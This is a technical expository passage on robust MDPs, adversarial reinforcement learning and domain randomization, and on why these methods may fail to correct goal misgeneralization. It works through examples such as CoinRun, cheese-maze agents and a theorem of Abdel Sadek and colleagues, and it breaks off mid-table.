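$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains the allowed probability distributions over the next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side computed from the current guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution. For well-chosen uncertainty sets, this takes little more computation than the ordinary method.

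The equation depends on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices anywhere else or at any later time. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind the journal article, illustrates an odd consequence with an urn. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later announces its colour. A rectangular adversary can assume that there are no blue balls when working out the chance that the ball is not green (1/3), and then that there are 60 blue balls when working out the chance that a ball that is not green is red (also 1/3). Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although its probability is 1/3 whatever the mixture.

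In a platform game, the counterpart is gravity that can change between jumps. A rectangular set is too pessimistic for a designer who knows that gravity is constant but not how strong it is. Iyengar proves that this problem partly goes away for a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, because the adversary then gains nothing by changing its choice when that state and action recur. But gravity is also the same for jumps from different ledges, and a rectangular set ignores this.

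Iyengar tried the method on randomly generated problems in which the agent had to decide when to stop and collect a payoff. The robust policies, built for 95% confidence regions, earned about 15% less than the ordinary policies under the estimated dynamics but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. The two kinds of policy differed in only a few states. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary, but they illustrate the usual tradeoff between expected and worst-case performance. Both kinds of policy were computed for the same reward function.

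### An opponent that pushes the robot

The robust Bellman equation is practical when one can list the states. For robots with continuous positions and speeds, researchers have approximated the adversary with a second neural network. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats differences between a simulator and the world as extra forces. High friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the point of contact. The adversary observes the same state as the agent and applies forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a hopping robot. Whenever the agent receives a reward $r$, the adversary receives $-r$. The agent learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen agent, and the cycle repeats.

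Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of five simulated tasks with standard mass and friction, then changed those values on the tasks where they matter. Agents trained with an adversary generally kept more of their reward than agents trained without one. Some also did better when there were no disturbances. The best two-legged walker trained with an adversary averaged a reward of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained without an adversary. The best hopper and swimmer trained with an adversary did very slightly worse than the best ones trained without it.

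When a cart carrying an upright pole was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up more. The cart could have handled a push the other way more easily, by slowing down. Against the hopper, the adversary worked against gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground.

This method only approximates a robust MDP. The strength of the forces stands in for the size of the uncertainty set, and training the two networks in turn may not find the true worst case. Pinto and colleagues warn that an adversary with too much force can always stop the agent from completing the task. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. Later methods add stability conditions from control theory or let the adversary interfere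 only with the agent's actions.

The agent learns balance, grip and recovery from such an adversary. The adversary benefits from any weakness that lowers the agent's reward, so it will exploit a wrong goal only if it can find a disturbance under which pursuing that goal lowers the reward.

### Why the worst case leaves the goal open

Suppose first that the intended goal $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$ give every policy the same return under all the dynamics in the uncertainty set:

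$$V^R(\pi;P)=V^{\tilde R}(\pi;P)\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and every }P\in\mathcal U$$

For each policy, the adversary then chooses from the same list of returns whichever goal is used to score them, so the worst-case return is the same. The designer therefore arrives at the same best policies. A larger uncertainty set makes the list longer but does not separate the goals as long as the equality also holds for the new dynamics.

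CoinRun comes close to this. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level, and the intended goal gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin. While the coin lies beside the end wall, a character that reaches the wall also gets the coin, perhaps a frame or two earlier or later. This is true however far the character jumps and however fast the monsters move.

Equal returns for every policy is a strong condition, and a weaker one is enough to keep the wrong goal in play. Suppose that each $P$ in $\mathcal U$, treated as a level of its own, is non-distinguishing in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense, so that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Now take a policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy under every $P$ in $\mathcal U$. By assumption, it also earns the highest possible intended return under every $P$. For any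 other policy $\pi$,

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V^R(\pi;P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';P)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V^R(\tilde\pi;P)$$

The inequality holds because no policy can beat the best return available under any given dynamics. So $\tilde\pi$ has the best worst-case return on the intended goal, even though it pursues the proxy.

The argument needs a single policy that is optimal under all the dynamics at once. Such a policy exists if the agent can observe the dynamics and adapt, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume for levels in their main analysis, or if the same behaviour happens to be best everywhere. An agent that can't tell which physics it is in may have to compromise, and the two goals can disagree about compromises even when they agree about the best policy for each physics. The following returns are invented:

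| Policy | Intended return, physics A | Intended return, physics B | Proxy return, physics A | Proxy return, physics B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Both goals favour the specialist in A under physics A and the specialist in B under physics B. But robust training on the intended reward selects the compromise, which has a worst-case return of 6, while robust training on the proxy would choose between the specialists at random with equal probability, for a worst-case proxy return of 7. The worst-case intended return of that random choice is only 5. Varying the physics can therefore provide some evidence against a proxy if the two goals rank second-best behaviour differently, but not if they give each policy the same return, as they nearly do in CoinRun.

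Small differences in return don't help much either, because training seldom finds an exact optimum. If the two goals' returns never differ by more than $\delta$, for any policy and any dynamics in $\mathcal U$, and $\tilde\pi$ is now a robust optimum for the proxy, then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V^R(\tilde\pi;P)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V^R(\pi;P)-2\delta$$

Scoring by the proxy instead of the intended goal changes a policy's worst-case return by at most $\delta$. This bound applies to both $\tilde\pi$ and the policy it is compared with, which gives the factor of two. With returns between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.01$, a policy trained for the proxy has a worst-case return within 0.02 of the best possible. An engineer would have trouble noticing that gap in the training curves.

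Robust training can produce either the right goal or the wrong one, because an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end wall can both be robust optima. Inductive bias determines which one results, as it does in ordinary training. Robust training over physics adds information about transitions but none about which object gives the reward.

Training against worst-case dynamics could still influence the bias indirectly. An adversary knocks the character into positions it would seldom reach otherwise, so the network sees more varied pictures of coins and walls. This might make the coin easier to recognize, or it might make "keep going right" even more useful, since a simple rule is easy to resume after a fall. The theory doesn't determine which effect would be stronger.

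### Two routes to the end of a level

The following example, with made-up numbers and no discounting, shows how robust training can change an agent's behaviour without changing its goal. The agent can reach the right-hand end of a level, where the coin lies, by making a long jump over a pit or by going carefully down into the pit and up again. The table gives the probability of reaching the end by each route.

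| Route | Normal physics | Adverse physics | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The coin gives a reward of 1, so these probabilities are also the expected returns. Ordinary training under normal physics selects the jump, because 0.95 is more than 0.90. Robust training selects the careful route, because its worst-case return is 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the jump. Choosing between the routes at random would lower the worst-case return. So robust training works as intended, and the agent is much less likely to fall into the pit under adverse physics.

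Both calculations come out the same if the reward is for reaching the end instead of the coin. Suppose both agents learned to reach the end, and in deployment the coin is on a side ledge that neither route touches. Both agents now earn 0 by the intended goal. Under adverse physics, the robust agent arrives at the wrong place 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary agent. Under normal physics, it gets there slightly less often than the ordinary agent, 90% of the time compared with 95%.

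As long as the end of the level is harmless, this makes no difference to anyone. Suppose instead that reaching it without the coin costs 5, perhaps because there is something fragile there. The expected losses are then:

| Agent | Normal physics | Adverse physics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, takes the jump | 4.75 | 2.50 |
| Robust, takes the careful route | 4.50 | 4.00 |

Under adverse physics, robust training has raised the expected loss from 2.5 to 4. The pit used to stop half of the ordinary agent's attempts, and that accident was protecting whatever stood at the end. Under normal physics the robust agent does a little less damage. If adverse physics occurs in a share $q$ of the deployment levels, the robust agent does more damage on average when

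$$0.90-0.10\,q>0.95-0.45\,q,\qquad\text{that is, }q>\tfrac17$$

Above that same share, the robust agent would have collected more coins if the coin had stayed at the end. Robustness therefore does harm with the wrong goal under the same conditions in which it helps with the right one.

The "worst case" also means something different here. For an agent that will be penalized for reaching the end, the worst physics is the one that makes the end easy to reach. By that measure, the careful agent is slightly better, with a maximum loss of 4.50 instead of 4.75. The adversary did not search for this case during training, because it searched for dynamics that lower the reward when the coin is at the end.

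### Which changes separate the coin from the wall

A disturbance can count against a proxy only if it creates a distinguishing level, and whether it does can depend on the proxy. The CoinRun agent has at least two candidate proxies, getting to the end wall and getting as far right as possible. The table applies to levels where the coin starts beside the wall and a character that reaches a solid wall lands on the coin.

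| Change to the dynamics | Separates the coin from "reach the wall"? | Separates the coin from "get as far right as possible"? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker gravity | No | No |
| Faster monsters | No | No |
| Random errors in the agent's actions | No | No |
| An end wall that lets the character through | No | Yes, if the character can jump over the coin |
| A coin that can roll away | Yes | Yes |

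Gravity, monsters and random errors change how hard it is to reach the end, but not what the character finds there. An adversary that controls all three can make the agent very good at platform games and still leave the two goals indistinguishable.

A level with a permeable wall and a coin beside it can distinguish the intended goal from the goal of going as far right as possible. Touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent with the second goal should jump over the coin and go out through the wall, which earns nothing under the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues used a permeable wall only for testing. If they had trained with one and left the coin beside it, an agent that simply ran right along the ground might well not have been corrected, because it would have hit the coin anyway and collected its full reward.

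A rolling coin gives the adversary a direct way to exploit the wrong goal. The adversary needs no information about proxies. Its reward rises as the agent's falls, and the simplest way to hurt an agent that always runs to the end is to move the coin somewhere else. Pinto and colleagues allow for this in principle, since their adversary may change the environment in ways the agent can't. But an adversary that can move the coin anywhere will also put it where no agent can reach it, and an unsolvable level gives every policy the same worst-case return. The designer therefore has to limit the coin to reachable places.

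Whether training against worst-case dynamics can correct a wrong goal depends on whether the dynamics affect how good the proxy is, not on whether engineers classify a variable as "physics". In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun levels, the speed at which things move has no bearing on which object gives reward. In the tree-chopping grid of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, "chop as fast as possible" is a good rule if trees grow back quickly and a bad one if they don't. Training against an uncertainty set that includes slow regrowth would count against greedy chopping, because a greedy agent gets the least reward when regrowth is slow. This could correct the wrong goal, provided that trees still grow back fast enough for restraint to increase reward. If no tree ever grew back, a patient agent could do no better than a greedy one.

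Even an uncertainty set that includes separating dynamics may not help, because the objective counts only the worst case. In the same researchers' Monster Gridworld, where agents collect shields, suppose the uncertainty set contains two possibilities: the monsters die out once shields have destroyed them, or they keep coming back. Again with invented numbers, say a shield-hoarding agent earns 10 out of a possible 20 if the monsters die out, and 5 out of a possible 5 if they keep coming back. Its worst case is 5, and no agent can have a better one, so hoarding is robustly optimal even though it wastes half of the available reward whenever the monsters die out. The adversary chooses endless monsters because they limit every agent to 5, and hoarding loses no reward under those dynamics.

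### What an uncertainty set can reach

Designers usually build an uncertainty set by starting from a nominal model, which is a best estimate of the dynamics, and including every distribution within some distance of it. The choice of distance measure determines whether an event that never happens in the nominal model, such as the coin moving, can happen under any distribution in the set.

A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a nominal distribution $q$ over next states and an alternative $p$, it is

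$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$$

and the set contains every $p$ for which this is at most some radius. If $q$ gives a next state zero probability and $p$ gives it any probability at all, the fraction has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. No finite radius, however generous, lets such a $p$ in. Iyengar's solution for the worst case makes the same point. The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that is larger for worse next states, and any factor times zero is still zero.

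If each route in the two-route example is a single transition with two outcomes, lowering the jump's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.50 is a divergence of about 0.83. Lowering the careful route's chance from 0.90 to 0.80 is a divergence of about 0.04. The radius can differ between actions, so a designer could include both changes. Including a moved coin would take an infinite radius, because the nominal simulator never moves the coin.

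Deterministic transitions are the extreme case because all the nominal probability is on one next state, which leaves nothing to reweight. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this fact in a proof, where two states that the agent can never leave in the nominal model remain inescapable in every member of the set. Similarly, if a simulator keeps the coin still with certainty, so does every model in a KL set around that simulator.

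However, the order of the two distributions matters. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, also describes sets based on the likelihood of the observed data. These sets limit $D(f\,\|\,p)$, where $f$ holds the observed frequency of each next state. A next state that has never occurred has $f(s')=0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so $p$ can give it some probability. Shifting 5% of the probability to an unseen event and scaling down the rest adds $-\ln 0.95\approx0.05$ to the divergence. This makes statistical sense, because coins may be able to move even if none has moved in the data.

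Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, also allows events that the nominal model rules out. Moving 5% of the probability onto such a state gives a distance of 0.05, the same as moving it anywhere else. Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move between states to turn one distribution into the other, given a distance between states. With a suitable distance between states, a small set can include a coin that shifts slightly, and a larger set can include a coin that ends up at the other end of the level. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers a contamination set alongside total variation and KL sets. In a contamination set, the dynamics follow the nominal model with probability $1-\rho$ and any distribution at all with probability $\rho$, so any state can come next.

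Even if the uncertainty set includes dynamics that move the coin, the worst case may not move it. A total-variation adversary moves probability from the best next states to the worst one. In CoinRun, that will be a state in which the character is dead, which is worth 0, because a state in which the coin has rolled to a reachable ledge is still worth something.

Contamination sets show this particularly clearly. If no reward is negative and the character can die, the adversary uses its share $\rho$ to kill the character at each step, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

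$$V(s)=\max_a\,(1-\rho)\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $p$ is now the nominal distribution. Dividing $V$ by $1-\rho$ turns this into the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$. With $\gamma=0.999$ and $\rho=0.01$, the discount factor falls to about 0.989. Training against an adversary that could, in principle, do anything to the level comes down to ordinary training of a slightly more impatient agent. In the levels with the coin at the end, an agent in a hurry has just as much reason to run right as before.

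Designers can rule out a moved coin before they choose any distance for the uncertainty set. If the coin never moves in training, they may leave its position out of the state, so no transition can change it. Or they may include its position but start every episode with the coin at the end of the level. The uncertainty set covers only what happens after the start, so the coin begins in the usual place however large the set is. A designer who wants the adversary to choose the coin's starting position has to add that choice explicitly, for example as a first transition from a dummy state into one of several levels.

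### Planners that look up the reward

The argument applies to a policy that learned from reward during training and no longer uses it, such as the CoinRun network. Unlike that network, robust value iteration takes the reward function as an input. It calculates a value for every state, including states that an agent starting in a training level would never reach. If one of those states has the coin on a side ledge, the calculation uses the reward for touching the coin there, and the resulting policy goes to the ledge.

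A planner that uses the correct reward function in deployment is therefore not open to goal misgeneralization of this kind. It can still fail because its model of the dynamics is wrong, which is the problem robust methods were designed to address, or because it can't search far enough ahead. But if its reward model is a network trained on levels with the coin at the end, that network may assign high reward to reaching the end wall, and the planner will then be effective at getting to the wall.

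## What domain randomization does, and why the randomized factor matters

Many engineers use domain randomization, which is less cautious than planning for the worst dynamics in a set. They train the agent on many randomly generated levels and maximize its average return, so each level counts only in proportion to how often it comes up. A wrong goal can survive this training if no level distinguishes it from the intended goal, or if the levels that do are too rare to affect the average much.

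### Averaging over many simulated worlds

The method comes from robotics. A robot can practise for much longer in a simulator than in a laboratory, but no simulator matches the real robot exactly. If the simulator's settings vary enough during training, the real world may be one more variation to the network. Tobin and colleagues varied the appearance of simulated scenes in 2017, and Peng and colleagues varied the simulated dynamics for robot control in 2018. Researchers at OpenAI used the method to train a control policy and a vision model in simulation and then transferred both to a real robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019), they recall that this took a lot of manual tuning, because they had to repeatedly alternate between choosing what to vary and trying the result on the robot.

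Automatic domain randomization starts with narrow ranges for the simulator's settings and gradually widens them. Its developers hypothesized that a network with memory, trained on enough variety, can't store a special solution for each environment and so learns to adjust its behaviour to whichever one it is in. But the procedure only varies the settings that the designers have chosen. If they haven't included the coin's position, it stays the same however long the procedure runs.

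Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe domain randomization as the standard technique for reinforcement learning in complex environments. The levels can come from a conventional simulator, from a neural network that generates playable environments, or from a learned model of the world. In their own version, the computer draws a new batch of levels from a fixed distribution $\Lambda$ before each training update, the agent acts in them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy. The objective is

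$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

where $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is, as before, the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$.

The argument about worst-case returns also applies to average returns. If every level in $\Lambda$ is non-distinguishing and the agent can see which level it is in, a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in each level also has the highest possible average return on the intended goal. Drawing more levels from the same distribution doesn't change this. The exception from the previous section still applies when the agent can't observe the physics. If the two kinds of physics in that invented example are equally likely, the compromise policy has a higher average return than each specialist on the intended goal (6 versus 5) but a lower one on the proxy goal (3 versus 7).

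### Nearly a hundred million levels and one place for the coin

CoinRun's level generator varies the layout and the hazards, which is a form of domain randomization. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, and Shah and colleagues made almost 100 million available to their agents. Both groups kept the coin at the right-hand end, and both got agents that ran there. The groups used different algorithms and networks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of more levels, but making a thousand times as many available didn't solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues conclude that this diversity "alone is insufficient" and that the agent needs a different kind of diversity.

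Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, without reinforcement learning. They gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each, a computer requests the value of each unknown in an expression such as $x+y-3$, then evaluates it. The letters, numbers and signs varied, but every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in $6+2$, it output the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

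The prompt contained no examples with zero, one or three unknowns, but only cases with zero unknowns caused problems. The goals "ask for whatever you need to know" and "ask at least one question, then answer" lead to the same behaviour with one, two or three unknowns, and differ only when there is nothing to ask. A test case outside the training range therefore reveals a wrong goal only if the two goals call for different actions in that case.

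### A partner who always knew the way

In the CoinRun and Gopher experiments, researchers deliberately kept one factor fixed. The agent that followed an "anti-expert" into penalties came from a project with a different purpose. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) set out to train agents that could learn a behaviour by watching an expert and repeat it after the expert had left. Its best agent, MEDAL-ADR, was named after its components: memory, expert demonstrations, dropout (the expert's disappearance for parts of an episode), an attention loss and automatic domain randomization.

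The agent moves through a hilly, three-dimensional world with obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. Each task has a random cyclic order for the spheres, which the agent can follow in either direction. The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct sphere after that, loses 1 point for an incorrect one, and earns nothing for going straight back to the last one. With $n$ spheres, a random guess at the whole cycle is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five. The agent earns nothing for following the expert bot, which has access to the order, but the attention loss trains the agent's network to predict where the bot is.

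The computer also generates new terrain and sphere positions for each task. The team used automatic domain randomization to vary the size of the world, the bumpiness of the ground, the obstacles, the bot's speed and how often the bot appears or disappears. The bot's disappearances teach the agent to remember the route, since an agent that can only trail the bot earns little reward when the bot is gone. But none of these changes makes the bot systematically lead the agent to the wrong spheres, so visiting the spheres in the order the bot showed still works as well as visiting them in the correct order.

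The team measured how much the agent gained from its partner. Let $E$ be the expert's score, and let $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$ be the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half of the episode, and not at all. The measure is

$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

An agent that ignores the bot scores about 0, one that follows it but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, and one that follows it and remembers perfectly scores about 1.

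In a small, flat world without obstacles or automatic randomization, the measure rose to 0.75 and then approached 1. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising. By then the agent had learned to find the correct order by trial and error and no longer needed the bot. When automatic randomization enlarged the world from 16 to 37 metres a side as the agent improved, the measure stayed above 0.7 and the agent never learned to do without the bot.

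The team wanted this because it was studying how agents learn from others. For an agent meant to pursue the correct order, though, the added variety was a drawback. Larger worlds make trial and error slower, so following the partner remained the better strategy. Randomizing the task's difficulty did not separate the proxy from the intended goal, and it seems to have prolonged the agent's reliance on the proxy. Shah and colleagues tested only MEDAL-ADR, so it remains unclear whether the independent agent would have abandoned a bad partner.

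The test put MEDAL-ADR in worlds 32 metres a side with obstacles and five spheres. Its partner was an expert, an anti-expert, or a bot that moved at random, and stayed present throughout. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. An agent that follows an expert to $k$ spheres earns $k$ points, while one that follows an anti-expert earns 1 point for the first sphere and loses 1 for each of the others, for a total of $2-k$. After 20 spheres, the totals are 20 and $-18$.

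With five spheres, the anti-expert's route has the same form as an expert's, since both visit all five spheres in a fixed order and then repeat it. Each sphere has two neighbours in the correct cycle, and the other two spheres are incorrect choices. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a bot that always chooses an incorrect sphere and never turns back goes 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1. The agent can tell the two routes apart only by the penalties, which it can observe.

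The agent had the memory and the information to notice that its partner was wrong. Its failure to do so limits how much we can expect from OpenAI's hypothesis that varied training teaches a network to adapt. MEDAL-ADR adapted to new terrain, new orders and a partner that vanished, all of which had varied in training, but it had no occasion to learn when to distrust its partner. Penalties in training may even have taught it to copy its partner more closely, because the partner was right and the agent had strayed from the partner's route.

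The upside-down view was also new to the same agent, which got stuck because it needs the image the right way up to move around. Changing the partner's reliability left the agent able to move but sent it to the wrong places, since it uses the partner to choose where to go. Training with flipped images would presumably teach the agent to cope with them, but it would still follow an anti-expert.

The original team suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns which ones to copy. This targets the right factor, but the mix of partners would matter. The agent may never learn to follow if too many partners are bad, and it may lose little by following all of them if very few are. Shah and colleagues mention the proposal but tested more varied training on CoinRun instead.

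### Moving the coin and the cheese

The remedy works well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this result as showing that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization, which is somewhat stronger than the original claim of a great improvement.

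Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They placed it at a random horizontal position, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and dropped it until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The researchers call this mild diversity. The range is narrow, but if the positions at 80%, 90% and 100% were equally likely, the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. Moving the coin a short way in most levels therefore worked, as did Langosco and colleagues' approach of moving it a long way in a few.

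Varying the cheese's position over a narrow range was less effective in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top right-hand corner and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

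One possible reason is that widening the region rules out one proxy but leaves another. Once the cheese can be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, "go to the corner" no longer earns the full reward, but "go to the corner region, then to the cheese" still does. The network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained with a region of that size, and its choices between cheese and corner roughly fit this pattern. A similar proxy remains for each larger region until the region covers the whole maze.

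The corresponding proxy in CoinRun is "run right until a coin comes into view, then get it". It is nearly harmless, because the character starts at the left and will reach the coin sooner or later. In a maze, however, the corner and the cheese can lie in opposite directions. This difference would explain why a range of 20% was enough in CoinRun while the maze needed a much larger one, though neither group tested this explanation.

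A few training levels that contradict the simplest proxy don't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal, because it can learn a different proxy that nobody considered. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with diverse training, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. They cite image classifiers as evidence that people fail to do this even in simple cases. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler.

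### How many levels have to tell the goals apart

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of distinguishing levels between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, using three grid worlds of 13 by 13 squares in which they could set this share, $\alpha$, anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They trained the agents with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which domain randomization stopped producing the wrong goal.

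| Environment | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The researchers measured each trained policy's average return in 256 distinguishing levels. A low return could simply mean that the agent was incompetent, so they made two further checks. The agents with low returns still did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy by reaching the corner or the dish, or by carrying more keys than they could use.

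The change from the wrong goal to the right one was gradual. In one maze, the researchers tried 122 positions for the cheese, with the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed. As $\alpha$ rose, the mouse reached the cheese in more positions, but some trained policies still failed at certain ones. An average return halfway between failure and success can therefore come from a mouse that reliably finds the cheese in some places and ignores it in others.

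The division between levels that distinguish the goals and levels that don't was only approximate. In about 7% of the mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, walls cut the mouse off from it. Every policy gets a return of 0 in these mazes, so they provide no evidence about the goal, and the share of useful levels was slightly smaller than $\alpha$. In Keys and Chests, the extra keys may lie on the way to the chests, in which case collecting them takes no extra time. The labels of 10% and 1% are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

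Domain randomization can fail because the randomized factor varies over too small a range, or because it varies in too small a share of training levels. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues again mixed the usual corner mazes with a share $\alpha$ of mazes whose cheese was confined to a square region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region, including one that covered the whole maze, so the share was evidently too low for any range to help. Langosco and colleagues instead placed the cheese within the region in every training level, so the region's size made a difference.

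Training often leaves the proxy in place even when dropping it would noticeably raise the return. At $\alpha=5\%$, a mouse that gets no return whenever the cheese has moved loses 0.05 on average. This may be partly because PPO learns only from what the agent tries. If the mouse heads for the corner and finds nothing, the missing reward makes those moves less likely, but it doesn't show the mouse where the reward was. The mouse has to come across the moved cheese often enough to learn to look for it.

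### How a small training loss can hide a large one

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about this danger. It allows for the fact that training never finds the very best policy. Let $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{dep}}$ be the distributions of levels in training and deployment, and write $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average return over a distribution. Suppose training may return any policy whose average is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

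$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

All returns lie between 0 and 1. As before, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and deployment, with $\alpha<\beta$, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that training may return, that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and for which

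$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{dep}})\;<\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{dep}})-\beta C$$

The proof can build such a policy level by level because it assumes that the agent observes which level it is in. In every distinguishing level, the policy follows a behavior that is optimal for the proxy but falls more than $C$ short of optimal under the intended goal. The definition guarantees that such a behavior exists. In every other level, the policy follows any behavior that is optimal for the proxy, which is then also optimal for the intended goal.

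Call the gap between this policy's return and the best possible return its loss. The loss is zero in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing ones, it is at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1, and it is more than $C$ by construction. Let $\bar\ell_{\text{train}}$ and $\bar\ell_{\text{dep}}$ be its averages over the distinguishing levels in training and deployment. Then

$$\text{training loss}=\alpha\,\bar\ell_{\text{train}}\le\alpha\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{deployment loss}=\beta\,\bar\ell_{\text{dep}}>\beta C$$

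The first result puts the policy within the tolerance, and the second gives the loss in deployment.

Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, $C$ is 0.8, and every deployment level is distinguishing. The policy's training loss is at most 0.01, well within the tolerance, but its deployment loss is more than 0.8. For example, in the small grid from the first section, where the cheese is two squares above the mouse, a mouse that goes to the other corner loses 0.9. If that grid makes up 1% of training and all of deployment, the loss is 0.009 in training and 0.9 in deployment. An engineer who looked only at the average training return would think the policy was almost perfect.

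The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the tolerance, not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the theorem. Policies that pursue the intended goal are also within the tolerance, and an algorithm with the right bias may select one even when $\alpha$ is 0.

A similar calculation shows when the training return does rule out a large loss. Losses can't be negative, so if the average over all training levels is at most $\varepsilon$, the average over the distinguishing ones is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With a tolerance of 0.02, the limits are:

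| Share of distinguishing levels in training | Highest possible average loss in those levels |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (no limit, since $\varepsilon/\alpha=2$) |
| 2.5% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.04 |

These limits carry over to deployment if the distinguishing levels there come from the same generator as in training, as they did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments. But if training moves the cheese only within a small region and deployment moves it anywhere, the limits don't carry over, even when a large share of the training levels are distinguishing.

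### Longer training and a more conspicuous proxy

If a wrong goal persists because training stops short of the optimum, more training should help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, the environment where domain randomization had needed the smallest share of distinguishing levels. With one such level in a thousand, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, further training helped less. Even after 1,500 million steps, agents trained with domain randomization were more prone to pursue the wrong goal than agents trained for 200 million steps with most methods that choose levels by regret.

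The agents in the rarest cases had seen very few distinguishing levels, however. Each training cycle ran 256 copies of the environment for 128 steps. If each copy received one new level per cycle, 200 million steps came to about 1.6 million levels, and 1,500 million steps to about 11.7 million. The expected numbers of distinguishing levels are then:

| Share | In 200 million steps | In 1,500 million steps |
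|---|---|---|
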